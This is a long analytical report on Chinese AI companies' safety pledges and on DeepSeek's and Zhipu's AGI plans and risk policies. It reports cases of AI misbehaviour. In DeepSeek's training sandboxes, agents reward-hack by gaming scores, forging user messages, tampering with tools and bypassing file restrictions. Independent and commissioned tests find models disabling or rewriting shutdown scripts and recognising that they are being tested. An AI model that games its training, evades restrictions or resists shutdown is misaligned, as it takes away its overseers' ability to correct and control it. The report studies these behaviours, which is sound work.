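CAICT asked signers to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The think tank also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks. It therefore knew of stricter commitments and recommended parts of them, but did not write those parts into the pledge.

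### The revision of July 2025

The revised pledge came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, led the launch at a session hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. According to CAICT's bilingual text, which the security news site Secrss republished, the additions cover international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

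The revised pledge names misuse as the frontier risk, and its new sixth clause no longer mentions agents, robots or uncontrollable elements. Concordia AI judged in its *Special Edition* on the conference that the revision put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but avoided defining the risks. It also reported that Yu had warned the same session about the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the new wording matches the concern of the pledge's main sponsor.

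Official guidance was moving the other way. Two months later TC260, the standards committee, made preventing loss of control a governing principle in the second version of its framework. The change to the pledge may simply have been tidying up, since it replaced a whole sentence that also dealt with bias. But CAICT is also the think tank that ranked loss of control from AGI as a medium-to-low priority, in the assessment that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025. CAICT evidently did not think the companies needed to promise anything more about it.

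Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part in the revision. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described the company as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader replied under the article that there had been no second round, only a plan for future work that nobody had yet signed. The reader added that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original pledge.

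Concordia AI's account fits the reader's version better. Concordia found a new website from CAICT and the AIIA showing that five companies had joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety. Moonshot and StepFun had a second chance to join but are not among the 22.

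The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletters from May to October 2026 announce no further round, although they cover new safety rules, talks between China and the United States, and individual labs' precautions. CAICT said in 2025 that it would follow up the pledge with disclosure and testing, and testing has advanced further than disclosure. In February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* called the most comprehensive overhaul yet, with much more attention to frontier risks. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, rates the benchmark above other Chinese efforts, partly because CAICT works with the AIIA to get companies to take part.

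### Whether the companies kept their word

Outsiders can't really tell whether the companies have kept the Chinese pledge. The website launched in July 2025 summarised 43 practices common to the signers, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show much about any one company. A separate Concordia AI survey that year found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. That seems at odds with the pledge to "proactively disclose" safety measures, but the clause is loose enough for DeepSeek to claim that it has complied.

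The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a lab has published a framework. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled their commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) likewise reported that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published no framework, and the version prepared for a conference in June 2026 repeats that finding.

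The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), however, records Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI and grades the leading companies. Its entries for some other labs draw on the companies' survey answers, and this one may too. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) named the 12 companies known to have frameworks that same month, and none was Chinese. Zhang and colleagues' count, which relies on a December 2025 review by the American evaluation group METR, agrees. Zhipu has given its own explanations for the lack of a framework.

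All 12 companies with frameworks had signed at Seoul, so eight of the 20 signers had broken the promise to publish one. The eight were the three Chinese companies, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. If eight of the 20 signers were picked at random, all three Chinese companies would be among them only about one time in twenty. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though three companies are a tiny sample.

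The usual excuses only partly explain the missing frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, but so did Nvidia and Magic, and both of them had frameworks by November 2025. Magic is a start-up, so being one evidently doesn't prevent a lab from producing a framework. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework for developers to adopt, so after that Chinese labs didn't have to invent a format. A signer may have thought its models too weak to count as "frontier", but it could reasonably have said so in a short framework.

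Zhipu and MiniMax most likely didn't publish a safety framework because nobody with power over them wanted one. American and European labs expected their governments to ask for one. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 that calls for such frameworks, and California passed a law that September requiring them from large developers. Chinese regulators have no equivalent rule, which is why Zhang and colleagues urge them to make one. If this explanation is right, Zhipu and MiniMax may be no less worried than Nvidia, but they weren't worried enough to write a framework that no regulator demanded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the European code or the California law existed.

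Like the Chinese labs, some Western labs were not founded out of fear of AGI, and their records differ. Mistral broke the same promise as Zhipu and MiniMax, but Meta and Musk's xAI kept it. Founding motive therefore only loosely matches which labs kept the promise. Meta and xAI face closer scrutiny from American legislators and the press than Mistral does, and that may have mattered more.

### How much the Western frameworks are worth

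Publishing a framework is the easier part of the Seoul commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell later whether it had kept its word.

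Companies have invited few outsiders to check their compliance. Outside reviews would be an obvious remedy, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which proposes them, notes that only a few companies, notably Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had promised to commission any. Bengio and colleagues cite research on earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models' weights from theft. Companies seem to have kept the least expensive promises, since watermarking costs less than serious security.

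In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company that pauses alone falls behind those that continue. The Seoul text allows signers to change their approach if they explain why, so Anthropic arguably followed the procedure, but the commitment it dropped was very close to the pledge's central promise. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks.

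Publishing a framework doesn't prove good conduct overall either. xAI published one and still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, and Mistral, which signed but published no framework, also failed.

Even so, the frameworks have changed what some companies do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Those safeguards addressed misuse, but they followed the process the Seoul signers had described, in which a test result leads to a restriction. Critics could also object to Anthropic's retreat because the original promise was in writing. Zhipu and MiniMax made the same general promise to stop in the extreme case, but they never defined that case, so nobody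 could tell if they went past it.

### Whether the pledges mean the same thing by safety

Besides the similar wording, Singer bases his case for convergence on a pattern in how China adopts international ideas. He argues that it often launches a domestic version shortly before accepting the international one, so that it can claim the idea has Chinese roots. In October 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit. On this reading, the AIIA pledge was a step towards accepting the Seoul commitments. Singer also notes that an earlier pledge, which the same alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020, formed the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

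Only some of what he wanted has happened since then. Two more Chinese companies signed at Seoul within two weeks of his article, but none has published a framework, and the revised pledge came no closer to including thresholds or a commitment to halt.

China Media Project thinks the similar vocabulary misled him. Both pledges call for "red-teaming", which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. But in the content standard that ten of the Chinese signers helped to draft, it means working through a bank of test questions on political and other risks. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed. To see how such testing affected the models, the group asked three Chinese ones to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models praised government policy and recommended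 no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some and advised staying within the bounds of national unity.

According to Zhang and colleagues, officials told developers in a February 2024 draft of that standard to pay close attention to long-term risks, specifically AI that could replicate itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The officials' idea of safety was therefore wider than censorship. But the 31 risks in the final version concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, and Zhang and colleagues are still asking for tests of catastrophic risk to be added.

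In a July 2026 notice, included in a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, China's internet regulator commended several companies for their part in a campaign against abuses of AI. It credited Alibaba with improving its keyword blocking, Zhipu with building a model to review text and images, DeepSeek with adding checks for anomalies in its training data, and MiniMax with blocking people from using its models to write viruses and phishing software. MiniMax's measure addresses a serious form of misuse, but none of the four has much to do with keeping control of an autonomous system. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, similarly describes labs that treat safety largely as compliance and regulators who concentrate on content.

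China Media Project is probably right about the companies' daily incentives, but little in the Chinese pledge directly supports its reading. None of the six clauses mentions political content or socialist values. Most describe what a competent corporate security department would do anyway: encrypt data, test for break-ins, plan for incidents and warn customers about a product's limits. Singer is right that the Seoul pledge shares this material, but the Chinese pledge lacks Seoul's distinctive promise to stop at a threshold. Signing the Chinese pledge is therefore very weak evidence about whether a lab fears losing control of AGI, though it is good evidence that the lab cooperates with the industry ministry.

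### Appeals that individuals sign

Employees can sign safety statements that their employers won't. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

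If someone at a Chinese lab didn't sign either document, that would be weak evidence that they were unconcerned. An Alibaba executive could hardly have endorsed the 2025 statement a month after the company made superintelligence its goal. The 2026 letter was a request to the US government, which many in Chinese industry see mainly as the source of chip restrictions, so an engineer in Hangzhou might well have thought signing unwise. A senior person's signature despite these pressures would be much stronger evidence of concern than a company's seal on the AIIA pledge.

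Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025. The statement came from a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists in Shanghai, and its other signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. It warned that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and called on developers to provide assurances of safety and on governments to agree on verifiable red lines. Zhu's signature doesn't commit StepFun, which had signed neither pledge, to anything. But Zhu endorsed a direct warning about loss of control, which the six companies did not do by signing the pledges.

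## DeepSeek: its AGI plan and what it has said and done about risk

For most of its existence DeepSeek said almost nothing in public about losing control of AI. In May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent four hours telling investors how he expects to reach AGI, and nobody at the meeting brought up that risk. In September he co-authored a paper that describes how DeepSeek's agents cheat during training. In December the company published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to give away, which require it to assess loss of control among other risks.

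### The plan that Liang gave investors

Outsiders know the plan from a transcript that leaked in July, which DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg hadn't verified the text and that the company hadn't immediately answered questions about it. Several edited versions are circulating, and an English one from the business site 36Kr is cut short and gets some sums of money wrong. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated a selection of the questions and answers and warned that its version may contain errors.

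The transcript is probably genuine in substance, though its general argument deserves more trust than its exact wording. Yicai, a state-owned business outlet, reported it as Liang's words, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. A forgery might also have angered him, but DeepSeek could have said the transcript was fake.

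Liang's beliefs matter a great deal at DeepSeek. The company raised about $7 billion in its first outside funding round, and The Low Down reports that Liang put up 40% of it himself.

Liang's plan starts with things language models can already do. One is chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, as DeepSeek's widely praised R1 did in early 2025. Another is acting as an agent, which means using tools and carrying out a task over many steps. Liang wants DeepSeek to concentrate on a general-purpose agent, above all one that writes code, and to leave agents for finance or medicine until later.

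The next step is continual learning. A current model stops learning when its training ends, so it doesn't get better at a job as a new employee would. Liang told the investors that this is what limits today's agents and that nobody has found a method that really works. He said that DeepSeek has many promising ideas and that exploring them takes few chips and no full-time staff. Meanwhile, about half of its core researchers are labelling data, because models that can't learn by themselves depend on examples people prepare.

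Liang puts continual learning first because he expects it to speed up DeepSeek's own research. Each model should help the company build the next one sooner, which he called "the fastest route to AGI". A new model therefore has to be useful to DeepSeek's staff first. He said models already help a lot, but only when working with people, and that general intelligence will come easily once models can keep learning.

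One investor asked whether there would be a critical point along the way. Liang doesn't expect a singularity, a moment when AI progress runs away. He thinks AGI will arrive gradually, but that progress may become "non-linear" as AI accelerates AI research. He sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do, and he expects AI to go beyond what people know. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with a move that experts at first took for a mistake.

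Robotics is the last step in Liang's plan. He said AI will eventually have to work in the physical world because most of what people need in daily life is physical. According to ChinaTalk, he considers "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, irrelevant to making AI much more intelligent, though some researchers think they are a necessary first step. He would rather build an AI that can improve itself and have it solve robotics, including the design of each new generation of robots.

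### Recursive self-improvement by another name

Liang doesn't use the term "recursive self-improvement" in the translated answers, but an investor said that continual learning is what people abroad call "recursive improvement". The two are not really the same, since a model could spend years learning the habits of one office without doing any AI research. But Liang wants continual learning largely so that models can develop their successors, which is recursive self-improvement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that China is further along this path than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers describe it in different terms. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites the argument, and Liang's plan fits it well.

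DeepSeek already uses agents to help train agents. An agent learns by practising in a great many software environments, each with its own task, and people can't build enough of them by hand. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* how DeepSeek has agents build these environments. Its researchers set the rules and run an internal platform that checks the quality of what the agents produce. This is a modest form of self-improvement, with people still in charge of the overall process.

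Both continual learning and automated research would make AI harder to oversee. Developers test a model before release and assume it won't change afterwards, but a model that keeps learning might pass a shutdown test in March and fail it in June. If models do most of the research on their successors, people will know less about why a new model behaves as it does, and a flaw in one generation could carry over to the next. A company that takes this route will need to find solutions to these problems, which may exist.

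Liang had several chances to voice concern about loss of control when investors asked him about models that train themselves, AI that evolves by itself and a possible critical point. He talked about data, intuition and speed instead. ChinaTalk suggested that he may be less worried about where the race leads.

Liang explained to investors what DeepSeek would do first, what it would do next and why, and no step in the plan depends on first finding a way to control the result. That is moderately good evidence that loss of control had little influence on his strategy, at least in May 2026. But an investor meeting is a poor place to look for concern about this. The investors wanted to hear about chips and revenue, and they didn't ask about danger either. Thorbecke points out that Anthropic warned investors of "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, but companies have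 to disclose risks in a prospectus and don't have to in a private pitch.

### Chen Deli's warning at Wuzhen

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave the company's best-known public warning six months earlier, in November 2025, at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. He spoke in place of DeepSeek's founder, Liang, alongside the founders of five other Hangzhou technology companies. According to Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’*, nobody from DeepSeek had addressed the public since February.

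Chen divided the next two decades into three periods, which Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) sets out in English.

| Period | What Chen expected | What technology companies should be |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon" in which people and AI solve harder problems together | "Evangelists" who spread the technology |
| 5 to 10 years | AI replaces some jobs, and unemployment becomes a risk | "Whistle-blowers" who tell society which jobs and skills are losing value |
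| 10 to 20 years | AI replaces labour widely and may destabilise the social order | "Guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild society |

By "whistle-blower", Chen meant a company that warns workers about automation, not the usual English sense of someone who exposes a danger that their company has hidden. His guardians sound more like people who worry about control, since he wanted them to ensure "human safety". He also said that earlier inventions were only objects of human intelligence, whereas AI could become an independent subject that surpasses it. He did not go on to ask whether people could stop such a system, as someone who feared losing control would. He argued instead that AI may not create enough new jobs to replace the ones it takes. He mainly feared mass unemployment and the disorder that could follow.

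Chen probably meant what he said, though Gizmodo thought the speech sounded like "the literal party line". Jobs and social order are safe subjects at a Chinese government conference, but Chen also told this audience that he viewed AI's effect on society negatively, which isn't an obvious way to please officials who want AI used throughout the economy. He spoke eight months before Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, so he can't have been echoing it.

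Chen's timetable is hard to reconcile with Liang's plan. Chen expects guardians to be needed between 2035 and 2045, which leaves plenty of time to prepare. Liang wants models to speed up building their successors now, and expects the pace to increase as they improve. Less than a year into the honeymoon period Chen described, DeepSeek's engineers described agents that tampered with the company's own training system.

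### What DeepSeek has published about its models' behaviour

DeepSeek said little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025, but it added a safety evaluation to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in Nature that September. The researchers tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful requests, in many languages, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said an external filter improved safety considerably. They also acknowledged that better reasoning could make dangerous instructions more practical, and that anyone could retrain a public model to weaken its protections.

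This was a frank assessment of misuse and harmful content, but it didn't include tests of whether R1 would copy itself or resist being shut down. The South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that same month that DeepSeek had privately run tests for self-replication. If the source was right, the company was checking for one capability that could contribute to loss of control well before it discussed the subject in public, though outsiders can't judge how serious the testing was.

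The 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues contains much more about models misbehaving, although most of it concerns computing infrastructure. Liang is the last of its more than 100 authors. The problem it describes arises from how DeepSeek trains agents:

1. The agent receives a task inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where it can run commands without affecting anything outside.
2. A program scores the attempt, for example by checking whether the agent's code passes a set of tests.
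3. The training process adjusts the model so that it behaves more often in ways that scored well.

One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about three million sandboxes a day, too many for people to watch each one. Agents can then learn reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended.

DeepSeek's agents searched the system's own files and logs for leftover answers. Some tried to forge messages that would pass for a user's requests, and some tried to tamper with the tools that carried out their commands. After the engineers restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to bypass the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Agents also searched the network for software that already did what they were supposed to write code to do.

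Other failures were accidents. In one security exercise, an agent ran its attack on its own machine instead of the target and crashed it.

The engineers responded with two sets of controls. The first limits which files and internal communication channels an agent can use, even when it has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. The second lets the agent reach only the network services listed for its task. Huang and colleagues write that these controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

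The paper's experiments measured speed and cost, not how often the agents cheated or whether the controls made cheating rarer. In one, a batch of tasks finished in about 35 minutes when each sandbox loaded only the data it needed, compared with more than an hour when it loaded everything first. The reward hacking incidents come from DeepSeek's production system, and they show that agents cheat in these ways but not how often.

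Press coverage made the paper sound more like a public warning than it is. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) presented it as Liang's latest paper, and Thorbecke quoted its description of agents as "untrustworthy". The word comes from a list of seven properties the sandbox system has to cope with, which also includes requests arriving in bursts. Security engineers routinely treat code as untrusted until someone has checked it. Huang and colleagues make no claim about AGI and treat reward hacking mainly as something that spoils training results and breaks machines.

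Even so, the team describes a small-scale version of loss of control. Engineers put up a barrier, and an agent looked for a way round it to get a high score. The team evidently knows the safety literature on this, since it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because agents that cheat in training are worse at real work. It had much less of one to publish the details, and a company anxious to look safe might well have left them out.

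DeepSeek probably has few people working on alignment. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Lab employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that slowing development is widely seen as too costly. The estimate isn't specific to DeepSeek, and CMLKevin and Sun are seeking funding to audit the labs' training environments, which gives them a reason to emphasise the shortage. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek lets its researchers spend about half their time on their own projects. So an employee who worried about alignment would have more freedom to work on it there than at most companies.

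### Tests of whether the models resist shutdown

In autumn 2026 two Chinese organisations published tests directly relevant to loss of control. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, took no money from DeepSeek and tested its V4.1 Flash model through the same public service that customers use. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

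The gap between the two figures suggests that the model wasn't trying to survive for its own sake. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour to a "drive to finish the job" that can override caution. In another long test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. The researchers' explanation isn't very reassuring, because an agent that treats the off switch as an obstacle to its work is still hard to switch off, and users won't always think to tell it that shutdown is allowed.

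The second evaluation is better evidence of DeepSeek's attitude, because DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance and designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The model, a version of V4 Pro from August, showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12% with them.

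Neither set of numbers reliably predicts how the models behave in ordinary use, because both evaluators found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the scenario as a game with no real consequences, so it isn't clear whether the results make the models look better or worse than they are.

DeepSeek paid an outside group, Concordia AI, to look for dangerous behaviour and had no right to suppress the findings, which is one of the strongest signs of concern in its record. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area, and that its safety had improved substantially since the previous version. But under determined jailbreak attacks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored some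 of the lost points, but anyone who downloads the model runs it without DeepSeek's guardrails.

### Liang's case for open weights

DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models under a licence that lets people use and modify them almost freely. In the 2023 interview, Liang said he didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money. Customers can run the models on their own machines for free, but many businesses pay DeepSeek to run them. Liang hoped for several hundred million dollars from such customers in 2026.

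Liang also doubts that secrecy would earn much more. He argued that too many companies are building models for any of them to make windfall profits, and that the gaps between them are a matter of time and cost. If he's right, a company that keeps its weights private loses the goodwill and outside research that openness brings and gains little in return. According to ChinaTalk, Liang seems to assume that AGI itself will be open. In his view, the United States keeps a lead in capability for now while China drives down the price of intelligence, as it has in other industries.

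In its December policy, DeepSeek also argues that open models benefit the public by speeding up research, encouraging innovation and letting outsiders inspect how the models behave. Open models also help defenders, who can build safety tools with a strong model and run it on their own systems, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in.

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add a filter, correct a fault or switch the model off the day it discovers a problem. If people have downloaded the weights, the faulty version stays in use for as long as anyone wants to run it, and some may retrain it to be worse. DeepSeek accepts part of this objection, acknowledging that its control over how people use a model weakens after release and that its guardrails don't come with the weights, according to a Yicai report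 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

Liang's case for openness is reasonable for today's models. A model with little ability to copy itself or act covertly is unlikely to escape anyone's control, and whoever runs it can still turn it off. The case gets weaker as models approach the AGI he wants to build. A mistake about a very capable model could do far more harm and would be just as permanent. Researchers could still get many of the benefits of openness from slightly weaker models. Someone who took loss of control seriously would therefore want to set a point at which to stop giving models away.

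### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of such a policy. The company said that, according to a growing body of research, the most advanced models may already have the potential to cause what it calls systemic risks (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). It named four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It uses "loss of control" to mean that people may no longer be able to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down.

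DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. To decide on the weights, it compares the model with the best open and closed models in each of the four areas, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
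| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of whether it could cross a red line, steps to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis finds a documented margin of safety, and the committee approves |

A model that is mediocre overall could still be placed in the top tier for its hacking ability alone. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek will also test it without guardrails, as downloaders will have it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reported.

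DeepSeek now has roughly the kind of framework that signers of the Seoul commitments promised, though it never signed them itself. It has accepted that it may have to withhold a model, which the Chinese industry pledge does not require. It also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so, and plans to test for both. Alignment researchers care a great deal about that distinction, and a company interested only in blocking forbidden content would have little need for it.

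The tiers, however, measure ability relative to other companies' models. By Concordia AI's measurements, V4 Pro would be an L1 model in every area, so the stricter conditions wouldn't apply to it, even though it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases. The relative standard makes some sense for misuse, because if a stronger hacking model is already free to download, a weaker one gives criminals little extra help. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's model may be more capable and still not resist shutdown. DeepSeek could then use its standard procedure to release a weaker model that does resist.

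The policy also leaves much to DeepSeek's judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal affairs and product, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek does require the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, which should help a little.

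A more basic limitation is that the tiers apply only to release. DeepSeek counts self-improvement among the loss-of-control dangers, yet Liang told investors it was the fastest way to AGI. A model that helps build its successor does so inside the company, before anyone decides whether to release it, so the tiers wouldn't slow that work down. Some recent steps by American companies do affect work at that stage. 刘, who presents DeepSeek's policy as part of a trend among AI companies towards stronger safety rules, reports that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, that Amodei had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

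It isn't clear why DeepSeek acted when it did. The four risks are almost the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for advanced models, and "systemic risk" is the term used in EU law, so the company may have been thinking of European regulators and customers. It was also preparing to list its shares, and TC260 had just told Chinese developers in its new framework that loss of control was no longer only a future danger. The Fangcun tests had drawn unflattering international coverage a few weeks earlier. Any of these could explain the policy even if Liang had not become more worried. But DeepSeek could probably have satisfied most of these audiences without agreeing to hold back its best models, a commitment that goes against what Liang had told investors to expect.

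DeepSeek hasn't had to give up anything under the policy yet. If it trained a model that matched the leading closed ones in one of the four areas and couldn't show a margin of safety, its own rules would require it to keep the weights private, which would disappoint the developers who made it famous. DeepSeek has promised that the published description of each future model will state which risks it assessed and why it went ahead with the release, so outsiders should be able to check at least part of how it applies the rules.

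## Zhipu (Z.ai): its AGI plan and what it has said and done about risk

Of the three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in summer 2026, only Zhipu answered the institute's safety survey. That August, Zhipu delayed publishing a new model's weights because the model was so good at hacking. Zhipu says it has a plan for keeping AGI under control, but by June 2026 it had published neither the plan nor a frontier safety framework. In its listing prospectus, Zhipu warned investors that AGI might never arrive, but not that it might be hard to control.

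### Five levels on the way to AGI

Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, explained the company's idea of AGI to a Chinese technology conference in December 2024. QbitAI (2024), a Chinese technology outlet, published his talk, which divides the route into five levels:

1. Using language, which Zhipu thought its models already did very well.
2. Solving complex problems, as OpenAI's o1 model had begun to do.
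3. Using tools, including operating the screen of a phone, a computer or even a car as a person would.
4. Learning by itself.
5. Surpassing humans, with the ability to investigate the laws of science or the origin of the world.

The fifth level is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. Zhang expected the path there to be clear and definite.

A year later, Zhipu's prospectus also described five stages. It said the company's models and agents had covered the first three, and called the other two "self-perception" and "consciousness". By "consciousness", Zhipu may mean something like careful reasoning that a model supervises for itself, and it probably doesn't mean that its models will have feelings. This reading is based on Tsinghua University's *Super intelligence*, a set of slides by Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, which sets out a five-year plan that began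 in 2019. The plan combines the two kinds of thinking that psychologists call System 1 (fast and intuitive) and System 2 (slow and deliberate), and the slides put "conscious" in quotation marks when describing how the system would make decisions. In Tang's example, a system that is asked who directed a film with scenes shot at a certain Los Angeles café has to find the films shot there, work out which one fits and look up its director. The planned system would also detect its own errors and reflect on users' feedback.

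Zhipu is cautious in its formal documents about when AGI will come. Its prospectus says the industry is at an early stage, and the company told shareholders in March 2026 that the journey is long. Its leaders have been more definite about the next year or so. On 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, Tang wrote to staff that the company would soon release GLM-5, a model for more complex real-world tasks. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026) reports that the letter also announced a new research laboratory.

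Two days later Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next. Tang spoke there alongside Moonshot's founder, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen and a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reported that the speakers thought chatbots were nearing their limits and wanted the industry to turn to autonomous agents. They also warned that the best closed American models were well ahead and might extend their lead.

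Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, doesn't expect a single breakthrough to produce AGI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates his conversation with the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors. Asked whether computing power, data or algorithms held AI back most, he answered that the bottleneck changes over time. Many people once thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI, he said, and later worried that the internet would run out of usable text.

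Zhipu gives its most detailed account of what it wants to build next in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its stock exchange name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The company describes itself as a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI". It expects to move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and a model writes it, to agents that plan, test and revise software themselves. It then expects to develop "digital engineers" capable of "self-iteration", followed by agents that complete long tasks. Zhipu also wants its models to become the core of a new kind of operating system, which would interpret a vague request, break it into tasks and allocate a machine's resources.

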